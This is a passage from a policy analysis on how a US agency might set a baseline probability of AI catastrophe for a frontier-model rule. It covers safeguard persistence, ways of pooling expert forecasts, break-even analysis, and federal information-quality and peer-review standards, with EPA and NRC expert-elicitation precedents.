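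The agency cannot use a number from either study directly in its baseline. A score of 53 percent does not mean that safeguards prevent 53 percent of catastrophes or have a 53 percent chance of lasting. A company might publish every report it promised and still miss a dangerous ability, or disclose very little but have excellent security.

### Will the practices last?

Competition is the most obvious threat to voluntary safeguards. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow looser requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, citing its competitors' progress as one reason.

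These changes make it hard to defend a baseline in which every current promise lasts for ten years. But they do not show that the companies stopped testing or removed their safeguards. Both companies kept a framework. A promise to halt development is also much more expensive to keep than a promise to test. The agency should estimate separately how long each practice will last.

Businesses that buy AI models want secure data and reliable software, so developers have a commercial reason to keep safeguards that provide both. Withholding a profitable model because it might help a terrorist mostly benefits people who are not customers, so developers are more likely to abandon practices of this kind when money is short.

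AI safeguards are also easier to remove than automatic brakes. A carmaker designs a vehicle years in advance, and the cars it has sold keep their brakes even if it later changes its policy. A developer can switch off a filter for all its users in minutes. EPA notes that when companies think a rule may be loosened, they tend to choose measures they can easily reverse. Developers that expect voluntary standards to change have the same incentive.

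A serious incident may make customers, investors and employees demand better safeguards, and legal liability gives companies a reason to keep them. This pressure is probably strongest just after an incident, so it may do little to prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning.

Even a small yearly chance that developers will abandon a safety practice adds up over a decade. Suppose developers have a 10 percent chance each year of permanently dropping a practice. The chance that the practice is still in use is 90 percent after one year but only 35 percent after ten, and it averages 59 percent over the ten years. An agency that used 90 percent for every year would greatly overstate how much voluntary safeguards reduce risk.

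### How much of the risk safeguards cover

The agency can combine these considerations in a simple formula:

*p* = *p*₀(1 − *c* × *e* × *s*)

Here *p*₀ is the yearly probability of catastrophe without the safeguards, and *p* is the baseline probability. Coverage, *c*, is the share of the risk that comes from models with the safeguards. Effectiveness, *e*, is the share of the covered risk that the safeguards prevent while in use. Persistence, *s*, is the chance that developers will still be using the safeguards.

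If *c* and *e* are both 50 percent, the safeguards prevent a quarter of the total risk while they last. With an 80 percent chance that they last, the expected reduction is 20 percent. The formula averages the risk if developers keep their safeguards and the risk if they drop them, so the risk in either case will differ from *p*.

The Accord's coverage is easy to overestimate. Its six signers might serve nearly all American users, but a criminal can choose another company's model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about six or seven months in cybersecurity. People who download such a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor what they do with it.

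The effect of this lag on coverage depends on the danger. Suppose closed models gain the ability to help novices make a virus at the start of 2028, and open-weight models gain it six months later. Safeguards on closed models would then cover all AI users for only 5 percent of the ten-year period. Average coverage would be about 53 percent if half of the attackers switched to open-weight models after that, and 5 percent if all of them did.

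Coverage may be much higher for dangers that defenders can remove within months. If an AI model finds a software flaw and the maintainers fix it before open-weight models can find it, a six-month lead is enough. Coverage may also be high for loss of control, because the most capable systems run first on their developers' own computers. The agency should therefore estimate coverage separately for loss of control and for each major type of misuse.

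Effectiveness is the least certain of the three factors. The best available forecasts for biological risk combine AI safeguards with DNA screening, so they don't separate out the effect of AI safeguards. The braking pledge had almost complete coverage and lasted, but it prevented few of the worst crashes because it required the systems to work only at low speeds. A developer's safeguards could fail in a similar way if they stop careless users but not skilled ones.

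Multiplying the three factors also assumes they are unrelated. If the developers most likely to drop their safeguards also build the riskiest models, the formula will overstate the protection. The agency can reduce this error by calculating *c* × *e* × *s* for each developer or group of developers and adding the results.

### Safeguards that forecasts already include

If the agency subtracts the effect of safeguards from a published forecast, it will probably count some of them twice. Most forecasters probably assumed that developers would take at least some precautions, and Saeri and colleagues told their experts to assume that existing practices would continue.

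Suppose a forecast implies a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, and the forecasters expected voluntary safeguards to reduce the risk by 20 percent. The agency can recover the risk without safeguards by dividing:

*p*₀ = 1 in 1,000 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25 in 1,000

If the agency instead used the forecast itself as *p*₀, its baseline would be 0.8 in 1,000. Every later estimate would be a fifth too low, including the estimated benefit of the frontier rule.

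Forecasts may also include future regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 75 percent chance by 2034. Panelists who expected early restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to the EU's new powers. Those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint replaces government action and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it.

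If forecasters gave a probability *g* to a rule like the frontier rule, and expected it to remove a share *r* of the risk, their forecast is too low for a no-rule baseline. The agency can correct it in the same way:

no-rule probability = forecast / (1 − *g* × *r*)

With *g* at 50 percent and *r* at 20 percent, the no-rule probability is about 11 percent higher than the forecast. If forecasters expected a rule that would remove 80 percent of the risk, the no-rule probability is about 67 percent higher than the forecast. Both corrections are small compared with forecasters' disagreements, which often exceed a factor of ten.

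However, the panel's 50 percent is not a good value for *g*. A single restriction in Europe would satisfy the question, and it would belong in the baseline because it could happen without the frontier rule. Restrictions under existing US powers would belong there for the same reason. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count as restricting a release because the models were already out, but the government did limit access to them without a new rule.

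A better solution is for the agency to ask its panel of forecasters for two estimates of the risk. The first would assume that existing laws stay in force, the frontier rule does not exist and developers are free to change their practices. The second would assume that the rule is in place. The difference would be the rule's estimated effect, and the agency would not have to guess what the panelists had assumed about safeguards or regulation.

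### Three baselines

Without such a survey, the agency can calculate three baselines: one in which most current practices persist, one in which competition and cost weaken them, and one in which only legally required practices continue. The example uses the *p*₀ of 1.25 in 1,000 calculated above and assumes a catastrophe would cost US residents $500 billion. All the inputs are invented.

The frontier rule would bind some developers that have made no promises, and it would require stronger safeguards. With the rule, *c* and *e* are both 60 percent and *s* is 100 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 in 1,000 in every case. The required safeguards cost $140 million a year, but companies would pay for part of that anyway. Their current practices cost $100 million a year, and meeting their legal duties alone would cost $25 million. Multiplying these amounts by *s* gives the expected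 spending without the rule.

| Baseline | *c* | *e* | *s* | Probability per year | Benefit of the rule | Cost of the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices persist | 50% | 50% | 80% | 1.00 in 1,000 | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Practices erode | 50% | 50% | 40% | 1.13 in 1,000 | $163 million | $100 million | $63 million |
| Only legal duties hold | 50% | 10% | 80% | 1.20 in 1,000 | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |

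In the last row, *s* is the chance that the laws stay in force. For simplicity, the other two rows ignore the legal duties that would remain if developers dropped their voluntary practices. Including those duties would lower the probabilities slightly, to about 0.99 and 1.10 in 1,000.

If an agency took the $200 million benefit from the last row and the $60 million cost from the first, it would report a net benefit of $140 million, far more than the net benefit under any of the three baselines.

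The rule's benefits are about 1.6 or 1.7 times its costs in all three rows, because both rise as voluntary practices disappear. That pattern depends on which practices developers drop. If the dropped practices were expensive but had prevented almost no harm, the rule's benefit would stay near $100 million while its cost rose to $100 million, and the net benefit would disappear. EPA similarly notes that if companies break existing rules mainly where compliance is expensive, assuming fuller compliance lowers the ratio of benefits to costs.

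The Transportation Department used a similar approach in 2011 for a rule on electronic recorders in trucks. It compared three versions of the rule against each of three baselines, and the same version had the highest net benefits each time, according to the Mercatus Center. The department therefore did not have to decide which baseline was right before choosing a version.

In the frontier example, the rule also passes under every baseline, so the agency could defend it without predicting exactly how long developers will keep their promises. The agency would still have to defend *p*₀, because if *p*₀ were half as large, the benefits would fall to $50 million, $81 million and $100 million, and the rule would fail under all three.

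## Combining conflicting estimates into one baseline

After an agency has converted its forecasts to yearly rates and adjusted them for safeguards, it must still combine the conflicting results into one probability for the expected-loss formula. The widest gap comes from the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and worried experts. By the end, the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' was 20 percent. The baseline can depend heavily on how the agency combines such forecasts. The arithmetic mean of these two is 10.1 percent, about six times the 1.7 percent given by another common method, the geometric mean of the odds.

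### Ways to pool forecasts

The median, or middle answer, protects against a careless respondent because it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. But it is unstable when a panel has two camps. If 12 people answer 0.12 percent and 11 answer 20 percent, the median is 0.12 percent. If two more people join and answer 20 percent, the median jumps to 20 percent.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20 percent becomes 0.25 and 0.12 percent becomes about 0.0012. For two forecasts, the analyst multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

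√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Converted back, that is a probability of 1.7 percent.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that each method is right in different circumstances. Averaging is right when only one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which, as when "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The geometric mean is right when both sources repeat the same evidence, or when both exaggerate what they know to a particular degree. Multiplying the odds without taking a root is right when the sources have independent evidence and started from even odds. That would give 0.03 percent here, lower than either group's forecast, but the groups' evidence was far from independent because they spent eight weeks discussing the same arguments.

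### Which method is most accurate

Tests on ordinary questions show little difference between the methods. *ForecastBench* (2024) combined forecasts from three AI models and got a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.197 with the median and 0.194 with the geometric mean of odds, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 0.024. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean.

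These tests can't show which method is better for rare events, because the methods give similar results on ordinary forecasts. For 20 and 40 percent, the arithmetic mean is 30 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 29 percent. Adjustments that help with ordinary questions may also cause large errors on rare ones. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which pushing the pooled forecast further from 50 percent improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 would cut a pooled estimate of 1.7 percent to 0.23 percent.

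The best evidence for unequal weights comes from the classical model, a method the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed for engineering and scientific questions. Experts answer the agency's questions along with test questions from their own field, typically around ten, whose answers they don't yet know. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

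The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy, which depends on how often the truth falls outside the expert's ranges, and on how informative those ranges are. An expert whose ranges miss seven of ten answers gets a very low accuracy score, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 tries. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to the product of their two scores. The result is a weighted arithmetic mean of their distributions.

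*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. It weighted experts by their performance on 80 percent of the test questions and checked the weights on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Performance-weighted estimates were somewhat less accurate statistically than equally weighted ones but had much narrower ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) had found the same trade-off in an earlier set of 33 studies. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018).

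Asking for ranges helps even without performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, and the true number was 200. When Cooke and colleagues pooled the experts' full distributions, the middle of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

An agency could apply the classical model to AI by asking experts test questions about next year's cybercrime losses or the next laboratory trial with novices. This would identify experts who are bad at judging their own uncertainty. It probably wouldn't settle the dispute over catastrophe, because in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Even if the skeptics earned twice the weight of the worried group, the average would fall only from 10.1 to 6.7 percent. The worried group's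 weight would have to be about 8 percent to bring the average down to 1.7 percent.

### Why cost-benefit analysis needs a mean

Suppose an official sees a chance *w* that the worried group's probability, *p*₁, is right, and otherwise accepts the skeptics' probability, *p*₂. If a catastrophe does damage *D*, then:

expected loss = [*w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂] × *D*

The part in brackets is a weighted arithmetic mean. Multiplying the damage by a median or a geometric mean instead does not give the expected loss.

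*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who estimate probabilities of 10 percent and 1 percent, when nobody knows which one to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 percent. If each expert is equally likely to be right, an insurer covering a $1 billion loss has to charge $55 million to break even, and would lose money on average if it charged the $32 million implied by the geometric mean.

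The drawback is that high answers dominate the average. The worried group's 20 percent accounts for more than 99 percent of the 10.1 percent average. If the skeptics answered one in a million, the average would still be 10 percent, but if the worried group halved its answer, the average would fall by about half. An agency should therefore check the highest answers most carefully, for example by asking the same people again in a "1 in X" format. It can exclude answers from people who misread the question, but it should set the exclusion criteria before seeing any answers.

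### When forecasters disagree about how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the dispute to differences that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

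Averaging such views produces a number that may represent nobody's opinion and that depends heavily on whom the organizers invited. They recruited 11 people for each side. With 20 skeptics and two worried experts, each giving their group's median, the average would have been 1.9 percent instead of 10.1 percent. Estimates from 11 people who share a worldview also aren't 11 separate pieces of evidence. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

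The agency can instead report each view as a separate scenario, which Circular A-4 allows when a single distribution would be hard to defend. The official still has to decide, and any decision implies some weight for each view, so the agency can calculate the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose one view puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. If the frontier rule costs $60 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe, it pays for itself when the official gives the higher estimate more than about a 5 percent chance of being right. People can argue about that threshold more productively than about a pooled probability, because anyone who opposes the rule on cost grounds has to believe that the higher estimate's chance of being right is below it.

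### The case against using the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the government should not base policy on estimates like these. They start from the principle that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government therefore has to explain its restrictions, while someone forecasting a horse race does not have to explain the forecast. This is a good reason to require an explanation for every number in the analysis, but a weaker reason to leave the numbers out, since a decision not to regulate also rests on a controversial belief, that the risk is small.

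Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is induction from similar past events, which car insurers can use because they have records of many similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar past events for extinction by AI, and consider comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution useless for estimating its probability. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, which leaves room for estimates of less unusual harms.

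Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which no comparable theory exists. Risk models that break an attack into steps help somewhat, but many of their inputs are themselves expert guesses.

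The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. The usual reply is that disagreement justifies a wide range rather than no estimate. Shulman and Thornley add that estimates need not be very accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. This argument holds only if there are good grounds for believing that the risk exceeds that value, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such grounds exist for extinction.

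A good track record can't make up for a missing explanation here, as it normally would. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Reliably telling them apart with the Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts, so a forecaster could overestimate rare dangers by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing. This is their most convincing point, but a forecaster who gives one in a million is just as untested until a catastrophe happens.

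Pooling forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect an upward bias, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that biases could also run the other way, but put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. An agency can't build that burden into its baseline, which has to be its best assessment of the world without the rule. It can apply a burden of proof later, when it decides whether the rule's benefits justify its costs.

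One reader of the essay also objected that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that good policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Another doubted that AI can have a baseline without mitigation, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. This second objection would be a serious problem for an estimate of risk with no safety work, but not for a federal baseline, which includes ordinary product development and leaves out only the proposed rule.

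### Does the argument cover smaller harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for extinction and nearly as strong for the death of a tenth of humanity. It is much weaker for an incident that causes $1 billion in damage, because insurers and the FBI have records of cyber losses, and researchers can test parts of a biological attack in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. A $100 billion loss falls in between, because events such as pandemics and financial crises have caused losses that large, but AI has not.

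Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), extends the criticism to the rest of the calculation. It argues that even the direction of an AI policy's effects is uncertain, since limiting access to powerful models could leave society more fragile. It recommends policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The frontier rule's risk assessments resemble these policies, but its mandatory safeguards would be harder to defend on the same grounds, so the agency could analyze the two parts separately.

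### Break-even analysis

When an agency can estimate a rule's cost but not its benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Circular A-4 recommends this break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, when effects the agency cannot quantify are likely to be important. Department of Homeland Security agencies often use it for counterterrorism rules, because they can estimate the damage from an attack more easily than its probability. If a security rule costs $100 million a year and an attack would cost $2 billion, the rule breaks even by preventing one attack every 20 years.

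For the frontier rule, the required reduction in the yearly probability is the cost divided by the damage:

$60 million / $500 billion = 0.12 in 1,000

That is about one catastrophe prevented every 8,300 years. Whether the rule can achieve this depends on the baseline. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100, the rule has to remove 1.2 percent of it, and if the risk is 1 in 1,000, it has to remove 12 percent. At 1 in 10,000 the goal is impossible, because the rule would have to remove 120 percent of the risk.

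Break-even analysis therefore reduces the need for a precise baseline without eliminating it. If the agency can show that the rule would remove a fifth of the risk, it only has to defend the claim that the baseline risk is above 0.6 in 1,000. The agency must measure the rule's cost against the same baseline it uses for the risk.

### A model baseline table

The table gives average yearly probabilities for 2028 to 2037, in chances per 1,000, for the three endpoints suggested for the frontier rule. Numbers marked "Forecast" come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel, converted to yearly rates. The others rest partly or wholly on judgment, and an agency would have to replace them with its own estimates.

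| Endpoint | AI progress | Current practices persist | Only legal duties hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 US deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in US property damage | Slow | 5 (judgment) | 6 (judgment) |
| | Not specified | 10 (adjusted forecast) | 12 (judgment) |
| | Rapid | 20 (judgment) | 24 (judgment) |
| At least $100 billion in US losses | Slow | 2 (judgment) | 2.4 (judgment) |
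| | Not specified | 4 (judgment) | 4.8 (judgment) |
| | Rapid | 9 (judgment) | 11 (judgment) |
| Death of over 10 percent of humanity | Slow | 0.4 (forecast) | 0.5 (judgment) |
| | Not specified | 0.8 (forecast) | 1.0 (judgment) |
| | Rapid | 2.1 (forecast) | 2.5 (judgment) |

The adjusted forecast starts from the panel's estimate for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which comes to about 40 in 1,000 per year. The US endpoint covers only harm that occurs in the United States and to which a frontier model materially contributes, but it also counts serious injuries and has a dollar threshold a hundred times lower. The forecast uses a guess that, on balance, the US endpoint is a quarter as likely as the panel's event. It then halves the result for slow progress and doubles it for rapid progress, which is roughly how much the panel's catastrophe forecasts vary with the pace of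 progress.

No forecast exists for the $100 billion endpoint alone, because the panel's question also counted any event with at least 50 deaths, regardless of financial damage. The table's values for this endpoint assume a power law between $1 billion and $340 trillion, the value of the American lives lost if a tenth of the population died. This curve falls far more slowly than the insurers' cyber curves. But a steeper curve could make a $100 billion loss less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, which is impossible because those deaths would also cost the United States more than $100 billion.

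The last column multiplies the third by 1.2, the ratio between the two baselines in the earlier safeguards example, which used invented inputs. The cells marked "forecast" are medians, but an expected-loss calculation needs means, which are probably higher. The forecasts also reflect whatever safeguards and regulation the panelists expected.

The agency can calculate what share of the risk the rule would have to remove to justify $60 million a year if the rule affected only one size of event. The table below takes its probabilities from the column in which practices persist and subtracts each endpoint's probability from the one above it.

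| Events prevented | Assumed US loss | Slow | Not specified | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $100 billion | $10 billion | 200% | 100% | 55% |
| Over $100 billion, but under a tenth of humanity killed | $500 billion | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Over a tenth of humanity killed | $340 trillion | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

A rule that prevented only the smaller events would almost certainly fail the test. In the bottom row, the damage is so large that nearly any claimed effect would pass, so passing means very little. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. The middle row is the most informative because the reduction it requires, 2 to 8 percent, is plausible but large enough to need evidence. Its probabilities are also based entirely on judgment, so the agency should first commission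 a forecast of the probability of $100 billion in US losses through 2037.

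## Information-quality and peer-review standards

Any baseline probability that an agency publishes must meet federal information-quality standards. These standards allow uncertain estimates based on judgment, but they require the agency to show where a number came from and, if the number is important, to have outside specialists review it before publication.

### The Information Quality Act

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a short provision in a spending law. The act directed OMB to write guidelines for all agencies and gave affected people a way to request corrections. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) divide quality into three parts. Utility is usefulness to the intended readers. Objectivity means that information is accurate, reliable and unbiased, and that the agency presents it clearly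 and completely. Integrity is protection against tampering.

A stricter duty applies to "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to repeat the analysis. Vought (2019), in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, added a practical test, under which information is influential if the same decision would be difficult to reach without it. The baseline clearly meets this test if the frontier rule costs $60 million a year, as in the earlier example, because the rule then passes a benefit-cost test at a baseline of 1 in 1,000 but fails at 1 in 2,000.

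The guidelines exempt opinions that an agency presents as someone else's. An agency could therefore describe an expert survey as background without meeting the stricter standard. Once it multiplies the survey's probability estimate by the damage from a catastrophe, it has adopted the estimate as its own and loses the exemption. Before proposing a rule, the agency must check whether outsiders could reproduce the results of any published study that the rule substantially depends on. It may still use a study that fails this test if it discloses the sources, methods and assumptions and documents rigorous checks of the result.

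For risks to health and safety, agencies must also adopt or adapt principles from the Safe Drinking Water Act. These call for a central estimate, upper and lower bounds, the significant uncertainties, and the peer-reviewed studies that support or contradict the estimate. An agency that reported only the worried experts' 20 percent or only the skeptics' 0.12 percent would not comply.

An AI developer that thinks the baseline is wrong can request a correction. Under Vought's memorandum, the agency must respond to each technical argument within 120 days, unless the developer agrees to an extension. Officials who had no part in the first response must handle any appeal.

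### What "reproducible" means for a judgment

Under OMB's standard, someone who analyzes the same data with the same methods should get similar results. For a forecast, the data are the experts' answers, so two panels can follow the same instructions and give different probabilities without violating the standard. If the agency publishes the questions, each expert's anonymized answers and the pooling formula, anyone can check the calculation, whether or not they agree with the experts.

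NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) uses two stricter definitions. It calls a result replicable if repeating the study with the same methods gives the same result. Some AI forecasts come close to meeting this definition. The AI Impacts median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and two separate panels in 2025 gave a median of 0.3 percent for a human-caused epidemic in 2028. NIH calls a finding reproducible only if it holds up when independent researchers use different methods. Estimates of AI catastrophe fall far short of this standard, since changing only the answer format moved one group's median 750,000-fold.

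NIH's definitions don't bind other agencies, but critics could quote them. An agency should state exactly what an outsider can repeat instead of calling its baseline reproducible.

Forecasts from AI models can also be hard to explain and reproduce. Vought's memorandum applies the guidelines to machine learning and requires openness about algorithms, parameters and assumptions. A developer may not disclose these, and nobody can rerun a forecast once the developer changes or retires the model. The agency should at least save the exact prompts, the model versions and every answer, including those it did not use.

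### The peer-review bulletin

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) exempts regulatory impact analyses from peer review because OIRA already coordinates a review of them, but it covers the data and models they use. The agency regulating frontier AI would therefore need peer review for its baseline model, but not for the impact analysis that contains it.

The bulletin has two tiers.

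| | Influential scientific information | Highly influential scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear and substantial impact on important policies or private decisions | Possible impact above $500 million in any year; or novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to other agencies |
| Agency's own scientists as reviewers | Generally avoided | Barred |
| Material for reviewers | Agency decides | Enough about key studies and models to understand the data, methods and assumptions |
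| Public comment during review | Optional | Expected when feasible and appropriate |
| Agency's written response | Encouraged | Required and published |

The baseline would probably belong in the upper tier even if the rule's effects stayed below $500 million, because a federal estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would be novel and controversial.

Expertise is the main criterion for choosing reviewers. The panel must also represent different scientific views, which doesn't require giving each interest group a seat. No one who helped produce the work may review it, and the agency must examine each reviewer's investments, employers, grants and consulting income.

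These rules are hard to satisfy for frontier AI. Many of the people who know the most about the models work for companies the rule would regulate. Outside researchers often depend on a few philanthropies for funding. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. A panel drawn from Coefficient Giving's grantees would look less independent than one might assume from its members' separate employers, although shared funding does not show that either group's results are biased. The bulletin allows a reviewer with a conflict if the agency needs that person's expertise, and suggests disclosing the conflict. Specialists in statistics, nuclear risk or expert elicitation could fill several seats, since much of the work under review is not about AI.

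The agency must ask reviewers about science and leave policy to officials. Reviewers can judge whether the evidence supports a risk of 1 in 1,000, but not whether the country should tolerate that risk. The bulletin advises agencies to get this review before they announce regulatory options, while they can still easily change the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* reports critics' concerns that the bulletin's first draft would create a centralized system open to political manipulation or industry control. OMB revised the draft substantially, and agencies kept considerable discretion.

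### Gold Standard Science

In May 2025, President Trump added requirements with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order lists nine principles, including reproducibility, transparency, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025) announced the implementing guidance that June and gave agencies 60 days to report on their progress. In January, EPA (2026) published a report on its own commitments.

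The order requires agencies to release the data and models behind influential information, including source code, as far as practicable and subject to security and confidentiality protections. They must also document how uncertainty propagates through a model. For the frontier rule, this means showing how the ranges for each input produce a range for the benefit, as in the power grid example.

The order discourages reliance on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The agency would not be assuming that a catastrophe will happen if it multiplied the damage by an openly stated probability of 1 in 1,000, though an industry lawyer might argue that such an event is highly unlikely by definition. The lawyer would have a better case if the agency used only the highest forecasts, or assumed that every developer would drop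 all its safeguards in 2028.

Another principle is that scientists should structure hypotheses so that evidence can prove them wrong. Nobody can test a forecast about 2050 before the agency has to use it, but the agency can pair its baseline with predictions that people can test sooner, such as the experts' answers to the classical model's test questions.

Congress may also change the underlying law. The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which the House passed on February 24, 2026, would give OMB a year to update its guidelines. Agencies would have to publish the critical factual material behind a proposed rule and let the public comment on it, with exceptions for legally protected material. The Senate received the bill the next day, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6329*. An agency could follow these disclosure rules now at little extra cost.

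### EPA's study of fine-particle deaths

The best federal model for eliciting a baseline probability from experts comes from air pollution analysis. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetized benefits in several of EPA's major analyses, so the total depended on the estimated effect of fine particles on mortality. In 2002, the National Research Council recommended that EPA describe the uncertainty in such estimates with probability distributions, using expert judgment where data were limited or conflicting.

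EPA began with a pilot of five experts, whom peers nominated from the members of two National Research Council committees. EPA says limited time and money kept the pilot that small. The full study started in late 2004 with 12 experts. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes how EPA's contractor ran that study. OMB analysts served on the project team, so the office that would later review EPA's rules could raise objections early.

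The team selected the experts through peer nominations, tested the questions on EPA scientists, and held a workshop on the evidence and on giving probabilities. Each expert then had an interview of about eight hours. EPA's *Elicitation Protocol* reproduces the script. Interviewers first asked about the evidence, then had each expert give five points on a probability distribution for the effect, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and adjust them while looking at a graph.

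At a second workshop, the experts saw everyone's results without names. The team did not seek a consensus. Four experts revised their judgments afterward, and each had to explain why. The experts' median estimates of the fall in adult deaths ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percent for each microgram of particles removed per cubic meter of air. Removing any one expert would have changed a pooled estimate by no more than 8 percent.

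Six specialists reviewed the study and praised it highly. Mansfield and Patil (2006), in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, also record their objections:

- Two wanted a skeptic of the link between particles and deaths on the panel. One of them worried that a search of published work would miss people who had not published in journals.
- Several thought some experts had confused two questions: whether particles cause deaths at all, and how many they cause if they do.
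- Douglas Crawford-Brown did not consider subjective judgment a proper sole basis for describing uncertainty. Warner North warned that others might quote the numbers without remembering that they were only judgments.

All three objections apply to AI. The second is especially relevant because an expert could give the probability of catastrophe assuming advanced AI arrives, while the agency wants the overall probability. The agency should ask separately for the probability that advanced AI arrives and the probability of catastrophe if it does, then multiply them itself.

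The review also had a weakness, because three of the pilot's four reviewers reviewed the full study as well. Walker, Gettleman and Roman (2004) name the four in *Response to Peer Review Comments on Expert Elicitation*. The three knew the method well, but under the bulletin, agencies should avoid reusing reviewers for highly influential assessments unless their participation is essential.

The procedure that succeeded for EPA may not produce a usable AI estimate. EPA's experts relied on a core set of studies that had followed people for years, and their highest median estimate was little more than twice the lowest. In the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, the worried group's median was more than 160 times the skeptics'. Careful interviews would document that disagreement but probably not remove it.

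### What nuclear regulators learned

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its procedure for using expert judgment after reviewers criticized the informal approach in its 1987 draft study of severe accidents at five reactors. For the final version in 1990, the NRC brought in more outside experts, trained them in probability and recorded their reasons.

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and an electric industry institute both used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and their average estimates differed widely. One of Livermore's five ground-shaking experts had raised its average far above what the others' answers implied. Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s with a better procedure, and the estimates fell. A committee that the NRC helped sponsor concluded in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls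 in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

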